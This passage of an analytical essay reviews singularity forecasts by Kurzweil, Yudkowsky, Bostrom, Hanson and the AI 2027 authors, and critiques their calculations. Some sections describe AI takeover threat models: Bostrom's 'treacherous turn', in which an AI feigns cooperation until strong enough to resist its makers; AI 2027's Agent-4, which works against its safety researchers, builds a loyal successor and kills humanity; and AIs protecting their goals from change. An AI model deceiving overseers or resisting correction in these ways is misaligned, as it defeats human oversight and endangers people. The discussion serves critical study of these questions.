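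The cerebellum simulation was one of Kurzweil's main pieces of evidence. Researchers at the University of Texas modelled more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections, then trained the model the way psychologists condition people and animals to blink, pairing a tone with a puff of air to the eye until the tone alone produced the response. When they deleted parts of the model, it behaved like rabbits with damage to the same region. This is a demanding test, but the cerebellum has unusually regular wiring, and learning to blink is much simpler than learning to plan or hold a conversation.

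The zoologist Thomas Ray objected that reproducing a brain might take the equivalent of billions of lines of code. Kurzweil replied that the human genome holds only 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million without repetition, and that only part of this describes the brain. For instance, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. His argument limits how much design information a newborn brain needs, but not how long people might take to discover the design. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later argued that understanding the brain gets harder as the work advances.

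Engineers built large language models by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without waiting for neuroscientists to map the brain in detail. That supports Kurzweil's expectation that useful software would follow powerful hardware, but it weakens his account of where the software would come from.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, when he thinks a machine will pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil has a more demanding version in mind than a short chat, which would be a weak test of general intelligence. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a version in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours.

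### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil did not expect the singularity to arrive as soon as a machine passed the test. He chose 2045 by comparing the machine intelligence that people would add in one year with the intelligence of everyone alive. The calculation in the 2005 book goes as follows:

1. One human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second.
2. Ten billion people, or 10<sup>10</sup>, together perform 10<sup>26</sup>.
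3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, as much as all those brains.
4. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computation. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each, so it adds 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>26</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second.
5. Dividing 10<sup>35</sup> by 10<sup>26</sup> gives a billion, so the machine intelligence added in that year is a billion times all human intelligence.

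The curve follows the same exponential before and after it reaches a billion. Kurzweil himself said that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite. He also wrote of a "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, but an exponential has no such point, and where the bend appears depends on the scale of the graph.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on how much machine intelligence he thought would count as a profound change. By his figures, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s, and a year's production of computing would roughly equal the capacity of all human brains. He decided that this was not enough. If he had required a thousand times human capacity, the same figures would put the singularity around 2036, and a million times would put it around 2041. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity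 is Near* reconstructs the calculation and describes his threshold as a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

The calculation also requires much faster progress than Kurzweil had seen. Going from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> between the early 2030s and 2045 takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months, whereas he put the doubling time in 2005 at a year. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy 10<sup>26</sup> until the early 2060s. His more generous figure for the early 2030s, 10<sup>20</sup>, assumes specialised chips and borrowed capacity, but still requires a doubling every eight months. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on the second feedback, in which the rate of growth itself keeps rising. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kurzweil gave 2050 as the date by which $1,000 of computing would exceed the capacity of all human brains.

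A large error in the estimate for one brain would matter less. If a brain needed 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second instead of 10<sup>16</sup>, the threshold would rise a thousandfold. Reaching it would take ten more doublings, or about four years at the pace Kurzweil expected by then.

A more basic difficulty is that the sum equates the number of calculations with intelligence. A billion times as much computing power might produce only faster human-level minds, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. Under his half-joking law of software, that increase would bring just thirty equal steps of improvement.

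### Enlarging the mind and outliving the body

Kurzweil proposed joining people to this computing power with nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller. He imagined billions of them in the capillaries of the brain, exchanging signals with neurons. They could replace sensory signals with a virtual world and add to a person's ability to think. He later predicted that in the 2030s nanobots would connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers elsewhere. Brain implants in use today are far from being able to do this.

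Kurzweil expected the machine part to dominate because biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part would at least double in power each year. If someone starts with machine intelligence equal to a thousandth of their brain's capacity, the two parts are about equal after ten yearly doublings, and the machine part is about a million times larger after thirty.

At that ratio it is hard to see how a merger differs from replacement. Kurzweil answers that the change is gradual, that the new intelligence derives from human design, and that trying to exceed one's limits is what makes people human. The first two points give his future minds a closer connection to us than Moravec's robots have. The third is less helpful, because a machine with no human past could also try to exceed its limits.

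Kurzweil said that people who refused enhancement would have machines as "devoted servants". He thought leaving them alone would take few resources, since the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, a character called Molly replies that people say they want to preserve the rain forest too. Her objection is a good one, because being able to spare the resources doesn't give anyone a reason to protect these people.

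Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so his own plans depend on medicine improving quickly. He relies on the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. If progress adds four months a year, the person's remaining life expectancy still falls by eight months a year, and it stops falling once progress adds twelve.

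In 2005 Kurzweil expected biotechnology to mature in the mid-2010s and nanotechnology about a decade later, so the immediate task was to stay healthy long enough to benefit. He has since predicted that people who look after their health will reach longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. Reaching it would not make anyone immortal, because accidents would still happen and progress could slow again. He preferred to say that people could live as long as they want.

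The law of accelerating returns is hard to apply to medicine, since faster computers do not shorten a ten-year clinical trial to one year. At a conference in 2003, the geneticist James Watson said that within fifty years a drug would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene, but no such drug reached the market in that time.

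### What he kept and what he changed

Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with the prediction that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He later admitted that he had found it hard to see beyond that point. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the next stage, an increasingly close connection between human and machine intelligence. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since then.

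Kurzweil's description of the singularity became more careful over time. The 2001 essay called it "a rupture in the fabric of human history". By 2005 he described the underlying growth as continuous and said it would look like a rupture only to people without enhancements. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both main dates, 2029 and 2045.

The promised gain has varied much more. In 2005, Kurzweil used the billionfold figure to compare one year's new machines with all human brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes another statement, in which people themselves "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes a millions-fold expansion, and in interviews he has promised sometimes a thousandfold gain and sometimes a millionfold one.

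The thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, the millionfold gain twenty and the billionfold gain thirty. At one doubling a year, the smallest would arrive twenty years before the largest. Some of the variation may come from measuring different things, such as one person's mind in one statement and the whole world's computers in another. But the forecast is much less precise than it sounds, because the date stays fixed while the gain changes by a factor of a million.

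### The six epochs and the milestone chart

Kurzweil saw the growth of computing as part of a much longer history, in which each stage uses the products of the previous one to store and process information in a new way. He divided it into six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules form stable structures that hold information.
2. Biology: living things record their designs in DNA.
3. Brains: animals store information in patterns of neural activity.
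4. Technology: people build machines that store and process information.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence, which begins with the singularity.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as efficiently as possible.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this history turns an observation about computer hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. The history makes the singularity seem inevitable, whereas a trend in prices would make it seem only likely. Many critics have called Kurzweil's account religious. He answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists.

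His evidence for this long acceleration is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall along a nearly straight line, from a gap of two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

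Critics objected that the choice of events shapes the line. One of them, Theodore Modis, was a physicist who studies growth curves and had compiled a similar history himself. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalled discovering that the subject had a growing following, and keeping his distance because it sounded "nonscientific".

Kurzweil answered that the pattern does not depend on which events he chose. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Two of the lists were by Modis, who had also merged events from many lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which showed the same pattern.

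This answer deals with the quirks of individual compilers, but not with a bias they share. On Kurzweil's chart, an event from a million years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than a million years, because the next event also lies in the past. Every point must therefore fall below a diagonal line. If compilers choose about as many events from the last thousand years as from the nine thousand before that, and so on back through time, the points will follow a straight line whatever the true pace of change. Compilers tend to choose events this way because they know recent history in more detail. A historian using the same method in 1900 would have found change accelerating towards 1900.

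Technological change may still have sped up. The telephone, for example, took about half a century to reach widespread use, while the mobile phone took about a decade. But the chart is weak evidence for a single law that holds from the first cells to the Web.

Modis also proposed a logistic curve, or S-curve, which looks almost exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off towards a ceiling. He fitted one to the milestones and, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, estimated that change had peaked around 1990. Twenty years after his original paper, Modis compared the exponential and logistic curves in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances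 in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

Modis deserves credit for comparing the curves with later events, but his test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, because both depend on someone's choice of milestones. A supporter of the exponential could nominate the smartphone or gene editing. Modis's date for the next cluster is only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, so the two disagree less about the near future than about what comes after it.

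When a growth curve levels off, Kurzweil replies that it describes only one technology and that another will take over. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, accepted that S-curves follow one another but argued that slow periods separate them, and he ruled out runaway exponential growth before the middle of the century. In computing, the evidence supports Kurzweil, because price-performance kept rising through four changes of technology without a long pause. No comparable measurement exists for history as a whole, and 28 selected events are too few to show whether a curve is still accelerating or has just passed its midpoint. The forecast of 2045 does not depend on the milestone chart, but it does require computing to improve even faster than it did in the twentieth century.

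## Yudkowsky and Bostrom on self-improving AI

Kurzweil expected people to keep helping to improve computers. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old member of the Extropians list, argued in his essay "Staring into the Singularity" that once machines did the research themselves, their speed would become infinite within four years. He later gave up this argument, but he still thinks that the first AI able to improve itself could get far ahead of everyone else. That AI's goals would then determine what the post-human era is like.

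### The halving series

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in a message to the list, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduced its opening lines. Computing speed doubles every two years, which Yudkowsky took to mean every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they design, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them half as long. The first doubling after AIs match humans takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months:

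2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4 years

To check the sum, let the total be *T*. Halving every term gives the same series without the initial 2, so *T*/2 = *T* − 2 and *T* = 4. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, Chalmers (2010) credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out this kind of argument in 1985.

The total is finite only under some strong assumptions:

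- Each doubling requires the same amount of thinking as the one before.
- Thinking is the only part of the work that takes time.
- The AIs do all the research and move to the new machines at once.
- Nothing in physics limits how fast a computer can run.

The total time is still finite if the first assumption is relaxed a little. If each doubling takes 50 percent more thinking than the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and the total is eight years. But if each takes twice as much thinking, every doubling takes two years and growth is an ordinary exponential.

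The second assumption matters more. By the eleventh doubling, the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install new computers in about seventeen hours. If manufacturing always took three months, however fast the designers thought, speed would eventually double about every three months but would never become infinite.

Before he announced the essay, Yudkowsky sketched the argument on the list, where Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness. Hanson also said that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Both objections are sound, because a machine that only runs faster has what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, and the whole series depends on the doubling rate.

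Yudkowsky returned to the second point twelve years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he asked how much faster Intel's engineers would improve chips if they had sealed computers from 2018. He said he could not answer because he did not work at Intel, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect a doubling every 1.8 months.

The essay also gave a date of 2021, based on computing speeds at the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends.

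### From hastening the singularity to choosing its goals

The announcement of the essay gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" This made sense given Yudkowsky's view of morality at the time. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled thinking in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand it better than people could.

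Yudkowsky reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so that case can be ignored. If life does have meaning, he thought, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it. He later saw that he had assumed, without justification, that whatever is right must be an argument that would compel every possible mind. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another post from 2008, he described his error as taking "a mysterious view of morality".

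Yudkowsky spent the next few years trying to make the singularity happen sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he listed the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to pursue them, which became the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Around that time he also began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first as a precaution in case his argument failed.

Yudkowsky dates the real change in his thinking to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. Since then he has treated the choice of an AI's goals as the main problem, and he considers everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete.

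### The argument from goals

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) set out the mature version of the argument, which starts from the claim that self-improvement compounds. To explain what this requires, he described the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

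Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them *k* was below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the pile only as an analogy, to show that the speed of a self-reinforcing process depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on how large they are. An AI can use its gains almost at once if it rewrites its own software or buys or steals time on more servers, but it has to wait if it needs new chip factories.

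He then compared three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, as in Vinge's half-joking law of software. A million units of work would yield about fourteen units of improvement, and reinvesting those fourteen would add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself much faster than the world around it.

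Chess provides some evidence for the fizzle, because giving the same program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against it. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving brains had not become exponentially harder. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also noted that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, as an AI could. The fossil record is reasonable evidence against the view that progress will stop at the human level, but it contains no evidence about minds above that level.

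Chalmers identified the assumption this argument depends on, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems a mind can design. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is about 12,500 times as intelligent as the first, assuming that intelligence can be measured this way. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both sequences begin with a 10 per cent gain, so one could not tell from early successes which sequence an AI was following.

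The next premise is that one project can get far ahead of the rest. This depends on how long its lead is relative to the time it takes to double its abilities. Suppose two projects grow at the same rate and one is six months ahead. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if their abilities double every year, and about 67 million times as capable if they double every week.

Yudkowsky imagined a leader using such an advantage to work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and use the products to build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that could not improve itself, predicted the structures of most proteins accurately, but no molecular factories followed. The first step therefore needed much less intelligence than Yudkowsky supposed, and the later steps seem to need much more than the first.

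The remaining premises concern what the winner would want:

- The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence can have almost any goal. Take a machine that can work out how many paperclips each possible action would produce, and connect it to controls that carry out the action with the highest number. Such a machine would have no reason to want anything else, because changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.
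- The complexity of value thesis holds that human values do not reduce to a short rule. An instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves out most of what people care about.
- The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give an AI reasons to acquire matter and energy and to protect its goals from change. An AI could therefore harm people without hating them, because in Yudkowsky's words "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

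If all these premises hold, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first self-improving AI has the right goals. If it does, it could give people nearly everything they want. Otherwise, it would take the resources they need to live. In 2013 Yudkowsky still thought that designing a "Friendly AI" with stable, humane goals was possible "in principle and in difficult practice".

The orthogonality thesis is convincing as a claim about which minds could exist, and that is enough to refute Yudkowsky's own view of 1997. It does not show how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce a mind with dangerous goals. The argument also leaves little room for an AI that shares most human values but gets some of them wrong. Yudkowsky answers that leaving out even one important value can ruin the result. A future optimised without regard for boredom, for example, might consist of one pleasant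 experience repeated forever.

### Bostrom's formula and the single dominant agent

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, brought this argument to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the question of speed into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort going into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which most of it comes from the system itself, so that optimisation power rises with intelligence. What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance:

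- If it stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows in a straight line.
- If it falls in proportion as intelligence rises, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, as Yudkowsky's series did.

The formula cannot show which case is real, because nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. But it does separate how much of the research an AI does on its own design from how fast the AI improves, two questions that people often confuse. An AI may do nearly all of that research and still improve slowly if the remaining problems are hard enough.

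Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A better program could use the large amounts of computing hardware that already existed, and a machine that learned to read could quickly absorb whole libraries. He distinguished fast takeoffs, lasting minutes to days, from moderate ones lasting months to years and slow ones lasting decades or centuries, and he considered a slow takeoff the least likely. In a fast takeoff, the leading project would probably complete its takeoff before the next project began its own. It could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely, and use it to form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

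Bostrom also explained why testing might not reveal bad goals. An AI that is still weak and wants something its makers would forbid has a good reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to resist them. He called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in the laboratory would be poor evidence of good goals, because a hostile system waiting until it was strong enough would behave like a friendly one.

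### The 2008 debate

Hanson had been discussing these questions with Yudkowsky since the 1990s, and in late 2008 they debated them at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of the Singularity Institute, describes the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Participants called this rapid self-improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

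Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be different from a company that improves its own tools. He imagined an investor considering UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Tools have always helped to make better tools, he pointed out, but the gains normally run out quickly or spread to other firms. Companies specialise and buy most of what they need, so a firm that tried to invent everything alone would fall behind the firms that traded.

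Yudkowsky replied that UberTool's employees would still have ordinary human brains. Better tools would help them work but would not change how they think. An AI could improve its own thinking process, and the improved version could improve it again. He also pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which came from a modest number of changes to a similar brain and left one species in control of the other's survival. Hanson attributed most of that gap to culture. People share what they learn, and most of their ability comes from a large stock of knowledge that no individual invented.

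Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share their improvements. Yudkowsky expected early AIs to be built so differently that a useful part of one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected developers to standardise and trade such parts, as other industries do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry by Dai and Crowley, records that they debated again, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and that Hanson wrote another post in 2014 in response to Bostrom's book. In that post, he objected that "intelligence" is a name for many abilities, not a single quantity that one project can suddenly increase. He argued that improving these abilities normally takes many separate innovations.

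In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games and surpassed every earlier version after about 40 days of training. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a fairly simple design can overtake a large stock of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that the result was weak evidence about general intelligence. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had implied. He thinks this makes matters worse, because machines became capable before any recursive self-improvement was needed. Hanson wrote in 2023 that the dangerous scenario still required several unlikely things to happen together, including one system improving enormously before its owners notice.

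The AI industry that developed after 2020 fits parts of both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. Large language models use a fairly uniform design, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, but they learn from an immense amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on shared knowledge would suggest. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, and methods have spread quickly between them, which favours Hanson so far. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when AIs do most of the research, so a close race before then does not refute it.

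### AI 2027

The most detailed recent story in this tradition is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander is a widely read blogger. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AIs to speed up the development of the next:

| Date in the story | System | Speed of research on AI methods |
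|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable coding assistant | 1.5 times the human-only rate |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which keeps learning after release inside the company | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better at coding than the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times, or about a year's progress each week |

In the scenario AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, an AI built by the American company OpenBrain, in February 2027, which makes it harder for the Americans to slow down. By September OpenBrain is running about 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. This is equivalent to 15 million human researchers, but progress speeds up only fiftyfold because experiments still need scarce computing power. AI 2027 does not assume, as Yudkowsky's 1996 series did, that thinking is the only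 thing that takes time.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 has been working against them and someone leaks the news. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government officials votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which gains the government's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. These become superintelligent under human control and negotiate with China's AI. Most people become rich, but a small committee gains enormous power over the future.

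The forecasts behind the story gave considerable weight to a pattern like the halving series. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, measured by how long the same work takes a skilled person, and the forecasters allowed for each doubling of that length to take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the infinite series of doublings finishes in five years. A critic who writes as titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of where it starts. The forecasters can fairly reply that a machine able to do any task a human can do would have no maximum task length. But this makes only some acceleration plausible and does not support the 10 per cent figure in particular.

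In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the speed in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85 per cent on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best models were then scoring about 75 per cent. If everything in the scenario after April 2025 happened at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, Agent-3 would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027.

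Their forecasts have moved in both directions. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 he brought the date forward to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his own by a similar amount. Both of Kokotajlo's dates are later than the scenario's. A revision of more than a year within a few months shows how sensitive these forecasts are to a handful of new measurements. A later chapter examines how far AI is already speeding up AI research.

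### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky no longer expects anyone to solve the problem of goals in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every human will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument less on the speed of self-improvement than on the way companies now make AI. Engineers do not write goals into a modern system but adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, without knowing what goals those numbers give it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from knowing that evolution favors passing on genes. The two expect a superintelligence to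 have equally strange preferences, which it could best satisfy in a world without humans. People would have only one chance to get its goals right, because they could not correct a system much more capable than themselves.

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to doubt that training will produce exactly the goals its designers intend. It is weaker evidence that any departure would be fatal, since people who enjoy sweeteners also care about their children. Engineers can also inspect and retrain a system many times, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that inspection works only while the system is too weak to deceive its inspectors. That answer depends on Bostrom's treacherous turn and on a gap in ability too large for any combination of people and weaker AIs to close.

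They want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence, places large clusters of AI chips under supervision and allows states to destroy data centres that break the rules. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a four-hour discussion between Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, who shares many of his long-term aims but opposes a ban. Miller considers a singleton the greatest danger and thinks a pause would make one more likely. His objection is strongest if a ban would stop open competitors but leave a secret project running. Yudkowsky thinks several competitors offer no protection if each is building something that nobody can control.

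## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson expects a crowded labour market, whereas Yudkowsky, his opponent in the 2008 debate, expects one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson worked in AI research for nine years before he became an economist at George Mason University, and he thinks ordinary economics can describe the next era fairly well. The workers in that era would be emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems".

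Hanson described this economy in a 1994 essay and expanded the idea into a book in 2016. In between, he estimated how fast such an economy might grow. In the 1998 exchange with Vinge that Finney and colleagues preserve, he suggested measuring progress by the growth of world output. That September he began a paper that applied this measure to the last two million years.

### Three growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the present. According to David Roodman in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long period. Nobody recorded prehistoric output, so Hanson used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population. Until recently most people lived near subsistence,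 so twice as many people produced about twice as much. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer estimates from genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

Hanson found that the whole series fits three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

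| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2020 |

Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years in 2000, and it has never doubled every 6.3 years. The difference comes from how he joined the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is a simple sum when *a* is 1. The switch is more sudden when *a* is larger and very slow when *a* is close to zero.

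The best fit for the arrival of farming was 2.4, a sharp change, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a much more gradual change. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied the farms, so the two grew together for a long time. On this reading, the world is still halfway through the industrial transition, and its economy's doubling time will eventually approach 6.3 years.

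To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks:

- If the jump is as large as the one to farming, the new doubling time is 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks.
- If it is as large as the one to industry, the new doubling time is 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks.
- The jump from brain growth to hunting gives a little over two weeks.

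Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the agreement is weaker than it looks because there are only three jumps, and one of them compares economic output with brain size. The doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on the two genetic estimates. Growing from 10,000 people to half a million takes 5.6 doublings, or about one every 220,000 years over 1.25 million years.

The choice of equation matters even more. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. This version adds a growth mode between farming and industry, and its industrial mode doubles every fifteen years. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. An economy that doubled every four years would be extraordinary, but very different from one that doubled every week or two. In the abstract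 of a later version, Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Hanson tested both equations by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The equation he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition around 2060. When he fitted it to the full data, the transition moved to 2020, when the old and new modes should contribute equally and the economy should double about every 12.5 years. World output has recently grown much more slowly, by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

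Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could come from a new mode or from continuous acceleration, with no separate modes. Hanson explains separate modes by suggesting that some ways of growing may need an economy of a certain size or density, or a technology that is still too expensive. A new sector can then grow quickly for a long time before it is large enough to affect the economy as a whole.

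### Copying a worker

The growth paper doesn't depend on any particular technology, but *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) had already described one that might produce such a jump. Hanson supposed that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program human-level AI. Engineers might then copy a mind without understanding it, much as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing why the software works. They would need a good model of each small part of the brain and a scan recording the state of every part and its connections. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate something scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that the engineers need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals.

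Once one em exists, a second costs only as much as the computer that runs it. It needs no childhood or training, so the em population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware. Hanson imagined an em contract lawyer who is offered a loan to pay for a copy of herself. She accepts if she thinks the copy would find life worth living after making the repayments. Even if most ems refused such loans, the few who accepted could do so again and again, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

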